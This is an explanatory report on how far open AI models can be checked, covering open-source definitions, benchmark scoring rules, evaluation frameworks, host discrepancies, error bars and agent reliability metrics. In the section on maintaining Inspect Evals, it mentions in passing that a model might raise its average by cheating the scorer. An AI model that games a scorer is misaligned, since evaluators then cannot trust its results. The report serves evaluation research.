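# Open-source interpretability research and open benchmarks for checking the reliability of AI systems

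## What is open in an open AI model, and what a reliability check needs

Developers of "open" AI models release very different things. Many publish only the finished model for download. A few also publish the training text, the training code, and copies of the model saved during training. The companies behind the best-known systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude, release none of this, so outsiders can only send questions to the owner's service and read the answers. What a developer releases determines which tests outsiders can run, and so how much they can learn about the model's reliability.

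### How a language model works

A language model predicts how a text continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. The smallest version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

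Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. If x₀ is the vector at the start and f₁ is the computation in the first layer, the vector after that layer is x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀). After the second layer it is x₂ = x₁ + f₂(x₁), and so on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Inside a layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately. The model uses the final value of the stream to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It usually picks partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

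The functions f₁, f₂ and the rest contain the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets these numbers, which then stay fixed whatever the user types. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes for a particular input. The weights are stored in a file that people can copy. Activations exist only while the model runs, so inspecting them requires control of the machine it runs on.

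Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer takes a model with random weights and has it predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The developer occasionally saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After pre-training, the model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training) and, more recently, on problems whose solutions a program can check. A fault can enter at any of these stages, and the final weights don't show where it came from.

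### Three levels of access

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may withhold everything else. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints.

| Check | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring outputs | Yes, for as long as the owner offers that version | Yes, on a copy that never changes | Yes, and on each checkpoint too |
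| Reading activations | No, though some services return the probabilities of a few likely tokens | Yes | Yes, and at each checkpoint |
| Changing activations during a run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining | Only further training, where the owner sells it | Further training, but no repeat of the original run | Further training from any checkpoint, or a new run on altered data |
| Searching the training data | No | No | Yes |

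Even in the top row, where all three columns read "yes", the columns differ in how repeatable a test is. The owner of a service can update the model or put filters around it, so a score from March may not describe the system that people use in June. Someone with the weights on disk can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model.

The bottom row matters because the training data may have included test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. A good score may then show only that the model remembers them. Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation in any model's answers, but they can search the training data for the test questions only if the developer has published it. Researchers have also used published data to trace some behaviours to particular training text.

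### The quarrel over "open source"

Many developers call their open-weight models "open source", and people who work on free software object. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the settled definition of the phrase for software, which requires a program to come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. Nobody had agreed what that form was for a language model. OSI consulted on the question for two years and published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's director, called the result "a starting point" (BigDATAwire, 2024).

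The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists what a developer must release: the software that turned raw data into tokens, the training software, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that the law allows the developer to share. Most of the argument was about the training data. OSI's requirements for it depend on its legal status. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find other public data and where to get data that is for sale. For data they cannot share at all, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough.

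OSI defends this partly on practical grounds. It argues that a rule requiring every document would confine open source AI to the small field of models that need only open data, and would rule out most medical models. OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* adds that anyone who distributes a large dataset across borders must deal with privacy law, copyright and database rights at once, a problem that developers of secretive systems never face. Critics answered that without the data nobody can fully reproduce a model or check its security, as Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* describes. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, disliked having a single pass-or-fail standard and told ITPro, in *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, that OSI should describe a spectrum.

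OSI's volunteers concluded that someone who wants to adapt a model needs the training and data-processing code more than the original data. That is a fair conclusion for that purpose, but a reliability check may need to establish whether a particular test question was in the training data. Even a careful description of a withheld dataset can't settle that. A model could therefore meet OSI's definition and still leave the last row of the table partly closed.

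When OSI's volunteers tested the definition on existing models, five passed: EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok failed because parts were missing or the licence was too restrictive. OSI stresses that these results are not certifications.

The newer and stronger releases do no better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe OSI asks for. Mozilla is somewhat imprecise about its standard, since the "ten points" it prints beside the count come from OSI's older definition for software, which has no rule on training data. The finding about missing data recipes does not depend on those points. As a counterexample, Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers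 and released the weights, data and training code.

The terms "open-weight" and "fully open" avoid most of this dispute because they describe which parts a developer has released, not the licence. Licences matter a great deal to businesses. Mistral Medium 3.5, for instance, has downloadable weights but a revenue-based exception in its licence, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Such a clause is usually acceptable to someone who only wants to find out whether the model works, but missing training data is a much bigger obstacle for them.

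### Benchmarks, reliability and interpretability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and people use it to compare systems. The result is usually an average, such as 90% correct. Reliability is a different property that covers how consistently a system does its task, how well it handles slight changes in the input, how predictable its failures are, and how much damage they do.

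Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions about medicine doses ten times, and both average 90%. Model A gets the same ninety questions right and the same ten wrong on every run. Model B has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time, so its chance of getting a given question right all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With enough testing, a pharmacist can find the ten questions A gets wrong and avoid using it for them, but B could get any question wrong. In the average, a dose that is 5% too high also counts the same as one that is ten times too high. Telling these cases apart requires repeating the runs, varying the questions and grading the mistakes, and researchers have developed twelve metrics for this.

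Repeated runs don't explain why a model fails. Interpretability research tries to find out by studying the model's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Its history of the field describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined individual units of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had programmed them to.

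A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. In a multiple-choice test, it might choose the correct option because correct options tend to be longer, and it would score well until someone wrote a test with short correct options. An outsider checking the model's reliability has a chance of catching this beforehand if they can read and change its activations. Barez and colleagues don't assume that understanding models makes them safer, and they organise their survey around that question.

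### Who builds the open models and tools

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and later became a non-profit institute. It trained the Pythia models for others to study, and it maintains one of the most widely used programs for running benchmarks. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit in Seattle that publishes the OLMo models with their data and checkpoints. The Swiss consortium that developed Apertus consists of two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. University groups also do much of the research on interpretability. Barez and colleagues come from Oxford, Tel Aviv, Edinburgh and a dozen other institutions, with some co-authors at EleutherAI and at companies.

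The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests advanced models. It writes its evaluations in Inspect, software it has released for anyone to use.

Most developers publish their open models on the website of the company Hugging Face. The site holds more than three million public models and a million datasets, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report. Many researchers rely on such releases. The same account reports that at the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed ones by three to one.

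Nearly all the strong open-weight models come from companies. The leading ones are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's self-named models. Meta, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI have also released weights. Some companies that keep their best models closed still publish research tools. Google DeepMind has released tools for its open-weight Gemma models, and Anthropic has released code for tracing a model's internal steps. Companies choose what to release, and they withhold training data more often than anything else.

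### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are usually a few months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the gap at two to five months, according to a summary by 凤凰网.

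Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about machine learning, made the most recent count in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He took each open-weight model's score and looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

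The figures only weakly support the common claim that this gap is closing. Epoch estimated the gap at about three months in October 2025, and its later estimate was slightly longer. In Raschka's data, the lag rises and falls from release to release. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The gap also depends on the task. On a software engineering test in the Hugging Face report, two open-weight models solved 69% of the tasks and the leading model solved 74%. On a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most other open models less than 10%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, from the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares results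 on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that some of the gap on private tests may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly.

The practical gap is even wider for interpretability. A researcher who uses an open-weight model through an ordinary hosted service gets text but no activations, as with a closed model. To get the activations, the researcher has to run the model, and the files for Kimi K3 alone take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the capability index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Small university groups will often be studying models that fit on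 a single graphics processor.

Fully open models are smaller still. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, the largest Olmo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion, and the larger Apertus has 70 billion. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion, about 16 times as many as Apertus and 34 times as many as Olmo 3. These totals exaggerate the difference in computation per token, because Ergo uses only about 55 billion of its parameters for each token, while Apertus uses all 70 billion. Epoch and Raschka measured the leaders among all open-weight models, so the lags they found are a minimum for fully open models. Separate tests are needed to show how far findings from these smaller models apply to closed systems.

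## Building and running an open benchmark

Scoring a model's answers is the only check that outsiders can run on closed, open-weight and fully open models alike, so reliability checks usually start there. Building and running a benchmark means writing the questions, fixing the exact text the model receives, choosing a rule for marking the answers, running the model and publishing the results. Each step involves small decisions, some of which change a score by more than the difference between two rival models.

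### From a question to a score

A benchmark starts as a table with a column of inputs and a column of targets, which are either correct answers or instructions for marking. For example, one question in ARC, a set of school science questions from Ai2, is what the Earth's core mostly consists of. The choices are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the target is iron.

The author then chooses a fixed prompt, meaning all the text the model receives around the question. It may include an instruction, a label such as "Question:", lettered options and a few solved examples that show the model what form an answer takes. Spaces also matter, because most tokenizers turn a letter at the start of a line into a different token from the same letter after a space. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts a space before each lettered option, so that the "B" in the list and the "B" the model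 predicts are the same token.

Marking is difficult because a correct answer can take many forms. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems being tested. Multiple choice avoids this by limiting the possible answers, but there are still several ways to mark each question.

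Suppose a small model sees the question about the Earth's core with options lettered A to D. It gives "Iron" a probability of 0.40 as the next token, "B" 0.25, "C" 0.15, and "A" and "D" 0.05 each. A second version of the prompt, which researchers call the cloze format, leaves out the options, and the software works out how probable each answer's text is as a continuation. Here the model gives "magma" 0.10 and "iron" 0.08, with the other two far behind. The probabilities are hypothetical, but developers use all four of these rules:

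| Scoring rule | What the software compares | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each letter | B 0.25, C 0.15, A 0.05, D 0.05 | Right |
| Exact match with the letter the model writes | "Iron" against "B" | Wrong |
| Probability of each answer's text | magma 0.10, iron 0.08 | Wrong |
| The same, divided by the text's probability without the question | iron 80, magma 25 | Right |

The last rule corrects for words to which the model assigns a high probability regardless of the question. It divides each word's probability by its probability after the prompt "Answer:" alone, which in this example is 0.004 for "magma" and 0.001 for "iron". Other corrections divide the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length in tokens or characters, because long answers otherwise tend to score lower than short ones.

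Whether "Iron" should be marked correct depends on how the answer will be used. A person would accept it, but a program that expects a single letter would fail on it.

Access to a model also limits which scoring rules can be used. According to the 2024 documentation of EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat services returned text without the probabilities, so outsiders could score those models only on their written answers. A table that scores open models by probability and closed models by written answers therefore compares the scoring rules as well as the models.

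Two other methods work without a list of options. In HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, software runs the model's code and checks whether it passes a set of tests. The result is clear, but running untrusted code is risky, so evaluators do it in an isolated environment. For open-ended answers, evaluators often have a second model compare each answer with the target. This scales much better than paying experts, but the second model also makes mistakes, so evaluators need to know its error rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below some limit.

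### The main open frameworks

An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on benchmark tasks and scores its answers. EleutherAI's harness is general-purpose. The user names a model and a task, and the task's configuration file supplies the dataset, the prompt and the scoring rule. The harness can also load checkpoints saved partway through training, so a researcher with a fully open model can see when a score rose or fell. EleutherAI's documentation gives the example of a small Pythia model after 100,000 training steps. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, deliberately take no view on which benchmarks matter, but they choose default settings for each task, which experienced users can change.

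Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, for which it selects the benchmarks itself and runs many models on them in the same way. CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. CRFM used simple, uniform prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction, partly because model makers had been reporting MMLU scores from unusual prompts. It cites a Google blog post about Gemini Ultra as an example.

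Ai2's OLMES is mainly a written standard, though Ai2 also provides software that follows it. It covers ten multiple-choice tasks and fixes details that the other frameworks leave to each task's author. Each task has a fixed set of five hand-picked examples, with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters so that a model gains no advantage from a tendency to answer A. For datasets with more than 1,500 items, OLMES uses a fixed random sample of 1,000. Ai2 designed it for base models, which have had only pre-training. Some small base models cannot yet handle lettered options, so evaluators run both the lettered and the cloze format and keep the better score, as Ai2 did for its own models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). This slightly inflates every model's score, but it prevents a small model from scoring near chance on material it has learned.

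The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* suits longer tasks, including those where a model uses tools. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The dataset holds the inputs and targets, the solver determines what the model does with each input, and the scorer marks the result. An example in the documentation uses the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether someone can infer another person's false belief. In one item, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah leaves, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The answer is the pantry, where she put it. The solver has the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. A second model scores the result. An evaluator can replace any part without rewriting the others, for instance by swapping the solver for an agent that runs commands on an isolated computer. Inspect logs each run, and people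 can read individual samples in a viewer.

### Keeping a shared collection working

Inspect Evals is a public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. The UK institute created it with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute in Canada. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their first eight months of running the collection, which held more than seventy evaluations by the end of that period.

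Much of the work came from volunteers in five-week groups, each with a technical project manager and five to ten engineers. A volunteer first wrote a plan covering the scope, the scoring and how to verify the result, and started programming only after the manager and a peer had reviewed it. Volunteers then tested each other's versions in pairs. The maintainers also read the logs by hand, because they could not tell from the average score whether a broken tool had lowered it or a model had raised it by cheating the scorer.

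To check a finished version, contributors ran leading models on it and looked for scores within 5% of the original paper's. Larger differences were fairly common, mostly because papers leave out settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. Contributors were to use the full dataset where they could afford it, but cost often limited them to spending $100 or running 10–20% of the items. The check is weak with so few items. If a model's true score is 80%, a correct version run on 100 items will give a score more than five points off about one time in six by chance, and a faulty version can easily give a score within five points.

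After a test enters the collection, people have to repeat the manual checks whenever its code changes. Abbas and colleagues wanted to automate these checks. They also point out that centralisation carries a risk, because a mistake in a popular shared version spreads to everyone who uses it. The UK institute paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported the volunteer groups.

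### Why the same model gets different scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper, although both sets of figures carried the name MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software. The company ran the same models through the original MMLU code, through HELM and through the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness. These are three of its results, in per cent:

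| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, and HELM checked the letter that the model wrote. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter and the text after it. LLaMA 65B ranked first under the first two rules and second to Falcon under EleutherAI's. GPT-NeoX scored at the level of guessing, 25%, under the first two and clearly above it under EleutherAI's. Contributors later changed the harness to match the original code, which made the scores comparable, but Hugging Face left open which rule is best.

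No single prompt is fair to all models either. On the harder part of ARC, Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral 7B scored 50% in the cloze format and 72% with lettered options, while Falcon 7B fell from 40% to 26%. Gu and colleagues show how this misleads people who copy scores from different publications. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% on that test and the newer Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%, but in Meta's own figures, which used lettered options, Llama 3 8B led by 11 points.

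Developers train assistants on conversations in a fixed layout, called the chat template, which marks where each turn starts and ends. A question in the wrong template looks unlike anything in the model's training data. A company that hosts an open model applies the template on its own servers, where users can't see it. *AgentProv* (2026) tested whether hosts used the official template by comparing the number of input tokens a host reported with the number the official template would produce for the same message. According to Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, 44% of 75 hosted versions of open-weight models departed from the official template, and some of them contained hidden instructions.

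Parikh found signs of added text in closed models too. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, a one-line question about today's date used 1,247 input tokens with Grok 4.7 and 12 with GPT-4o. Differences in how the two models split text can't explain a hundredfold gap. The extra text was the same on every call. Its content is unknown, and the test could not show whether OpenRouter or the model's owner had added it.

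Numerical precision can also change a model's output. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and hosts may round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. This process, called quantisation, slightly changes every activation. When two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model selects, and that affects all the text that follows. Outputs can differ even when the weights aren't rounded, because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding of the results. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B produced 80 different texts in a thousand completions at temperature zero, a setting that should always select the most probable token.

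### When hosts run the same weights differently

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users repeatedly complained about odd benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that wrong sampling settings caused a large share of these scores. The company enforced the right settings on its own service, then compared other hosts with that service and found widespread differences.

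Moonshot had already published a test for failures in tool calls, the messages in which a model requests an action such as a web search. A tool call has to follow an exact format or the program receiving it will reject it. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, the software sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot used, then compares when the model calls a tool, and with what content, against Moonshot's results. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer tried the test on Kimi K2 with vLLM, a popular open program for running models. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no format errors. The engineer's first attempt, with the same weights, produced very different results.

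A host that produces the correct format may still behave differently from the original. In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from 15 November 2025, the host Fireworks called a tool 1,703 times, while Moonshot's service called one 1,958 times. Moonshot's second service, Turbo, made 1,984 calls, which gives a rough idea of how much the developer's own runs can differ.

With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of six checks. One confirms that the host enforces the right settings, and another uses long mathematical answers to expose rounding damage that short tests miss. Running all six took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot isn't a neutral judge, because it sells access to its models in competition with the hosts it tests and uses its own service as the standard. But hosts can rerun all the checks except the software engineering test,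 which Moonshot has not released.

Parikh's audit of October 2026 is more independent and much cheaper, at $7.20. It identifies a model by comparing its one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" with the answers that 94 known models usually give. Of 96 hosted versions of 13 open models, 92 matched the model their host named. One host was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. Another mismatch looked like the right model with its reasoning switched off, and Parikh could not resolve the remaining two.

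A match shows only that no other known model fits better. Eighteen of the matching hosts still differed measurably from others serving the same model. Reasoning settings accounted for some of these differences. Of 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, eleven had the model reason on nearly every question, three never did, and one did so about a third of the time. Hosts can also reduce the length of text a model accepts, a difference that *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recorded. To get a repeatable score, an evaluator has to run the weights on their own machine, or at least use a single host and record its settings.

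### Deciding whether a lead is real

Even with identical software and settings, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error estimates how far it would typically move if someone drew a fresh set of the same kind. For a test with n independent items marked right or wrong, and a share p of correct answers, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A model that gets 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 76.5% to 83.5%. Smaller tests are less precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for a model that scores 50% on 164 items, the size of HumanEval.

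Suppose a second model gets 83% on the same 500 items. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 2.5 points. The 3-point lead is then about 1.2 standard errors, a gap that chance could easily produce.

But both models answered the same questions, so an item that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference in score on each item instead. Suppose only the second model is right on 20 items, only the first is right on 5, and they agree on the other 475. The difference is +1 on 20 items, −1 on 5 and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 15/500 = 0.03 and its variance is 25/500 − 0.03² = 0.049. The standard error is √(0.049/500) = 0.0099, or 1.0 point. The same lead is now about 3.0 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the second model is better at this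 kind of question.

A reader could not have learned this from the averages alone. Suppose the models had disagreed on many more items, with only the better model right on 83 and only the worse one right on 68. They would still have scored 83% and 80%, and the paired calculation would have given 1.2 standard errors again. Readers need each model's mark on every item to tell these situations apart, which is a strong practical reason to publish full logs. Printing one error bar beside each model on a leaderboard would not solve the problem, because the error of a comparison depends on which two models are compared.

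The simple formula for standard error assumes that test items are unrelated, which is often untrue. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French is likely to fail it in German too. Miller calculated a standard error on MGSM of 0.86 points with the simple formula and 1.62 points after grouping the translations of each problem. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%.

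Running each question several times removes some noise, but each extra run helps less. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with a single run, two runs per question cut the variance of the average by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the set of questions stays the same. Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is, which matters particularly for agents.

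Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless people will use the model at that setting. It changes the model's behaviour, and it can turn a 60% chance of a right answer into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure, which makes scores vary more from question to question.

*evalci* (2026) is an open library that packages decades-old statistical methods for analysing tables of item-by-item results. Its error bars account for the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. They do not account for wrong answer keys, test questions in the training data, or differences in scoring rules, which caused the 15-point gap between two versions of MMLU.

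### Sharing results in one format

Each framework saves its results differently, so comparing logs from several sources can take weeks of conversion. In February 2026, a research group called the EvalEval Coalition launched a shared format, Every Eval Ever. Contributors can also post their scores to model pages on Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition, according to its *Introducing Evaluation Cards*.

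In *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), each record lists who ran the test, which model and host they used, the sampling settings, what the metric means and, optionally, every prompt and answer. A separate field shows whether the model's developer or someone independent ran the test. The coalition supplies converters for HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. When two sources report different scores, the database keeps both.

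Most records in the database omit details about how the model was run. In 98% of rows, the host or platform that ran the model is missing or unknown. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of rows include the temperature. The coalition accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results, but many of the scores it has collected can't be compared carefully.

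Benchmark records are more useful when they include item-level data. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared their results with Stanford's, item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs had no items in common because a change in the data software had reordered the rows before sampling. On another, Stanford's logs contained empty answers from a Pythia model, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. The researchers could find both problems because Stanford had published its raw outputs. Some smaller disagreements remained, and the researchers could not always identify the cause when the logs lacked details of how the model had been run.

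## Measuring reliability over repeated and altered runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measure reliability separately from accuracy. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they score with twelve metrics. They took these four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

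The researchers tested agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop with access to tools. The 15 models were all closed and came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026. The researchers used two open benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They took the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer who wants, for example, an earlier flight, and the scorer checks whether the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. They ran every task five times unchanged, then again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats.

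*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses the stricter engineering definition of reliability, which is tied to a stated period and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that they can't meet this definition, because nobody knows the full range of requests an agent will receive. Their scores help to compare agents but don't predict how often one will fail in a particular workplace.

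### Consistency

For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Outcome consistency is the mean over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

A task's consistency score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Two agents can both have an accuracy of 80% on ten tasks but differ in consistency. If agent A always solves eight tasks and never solves the other two, each task scores 1, so its consistency is 1. If agent B solves each task 80% of the time, its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

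With few runs, the formula gives inconsistent agents scores that are too high. Over five runs, B will sometimes succeed every time by luck, and its expected score is 0.36 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2/5, or about 0.49. Even an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.20. An agent that fails every task on every run scores a perfect 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The least accurate agent in the study solved 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of ten others.

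An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result. Four readers of the preprint independently noticed the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which now has the corrected scores, ranging from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers' first announcement, made before the correction, gave a range of 30% to 75%.

Three more metrics compare how often the agent used each type of action, the order of its actions, and how much cost, time and other resources varied between runs. Princeton University's *Methodology* restricts the two comparisons of actions to successful runs. Agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for using similar actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for using them in a similar order. The researchers interpret the lower scores for order as a weakness in planning, though some of the gap is built in, since two runs with the same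 sequence must also have the same mix of actions. Variation in the agent's actions matters much more to an auditor than to someone who only wants the answer.

### Counting repeated successes

Yao and colleagues, who built τ-bench, introduced a measure in 2024 that is easier to interpret. It is called pass^k and is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain the difference in terms of use: pass@k shows whether retries can rescue a task, while pass^k shows whether success is reproducible. The two measures rank agents A and B in opposite orders:

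| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 80% | 33% |

B is better for a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. For refunds, where the first attempt takes effect, A is easier to manage because its owner can send the two bad tasks to a person.

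To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs a task n times, counts c successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. This is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Results for different values of k aren't comparable, because pass^k falls or stays the same as k rises.

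*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never solves. The "sometimes" group can be large. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared repeated runs of 50 tasks and found that the share with varying results ranged from 18% for the agent it labels GPT-Sol to 46% for the one it labels Sonnet. Among these tasks, recorded successes tended to get worse when repeated and recorded failures tended to improve. The changes nearly cancelled out in the average, so the overall score looked stable even though many individual results had changed.

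### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Random sampling explains much of this variation, but outputs can differ even at temperature zero because of rounding.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and is still at 100 after the second 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in every layer of a model. They split these sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. Other customers' requests can therefore change the last digits of an activation.

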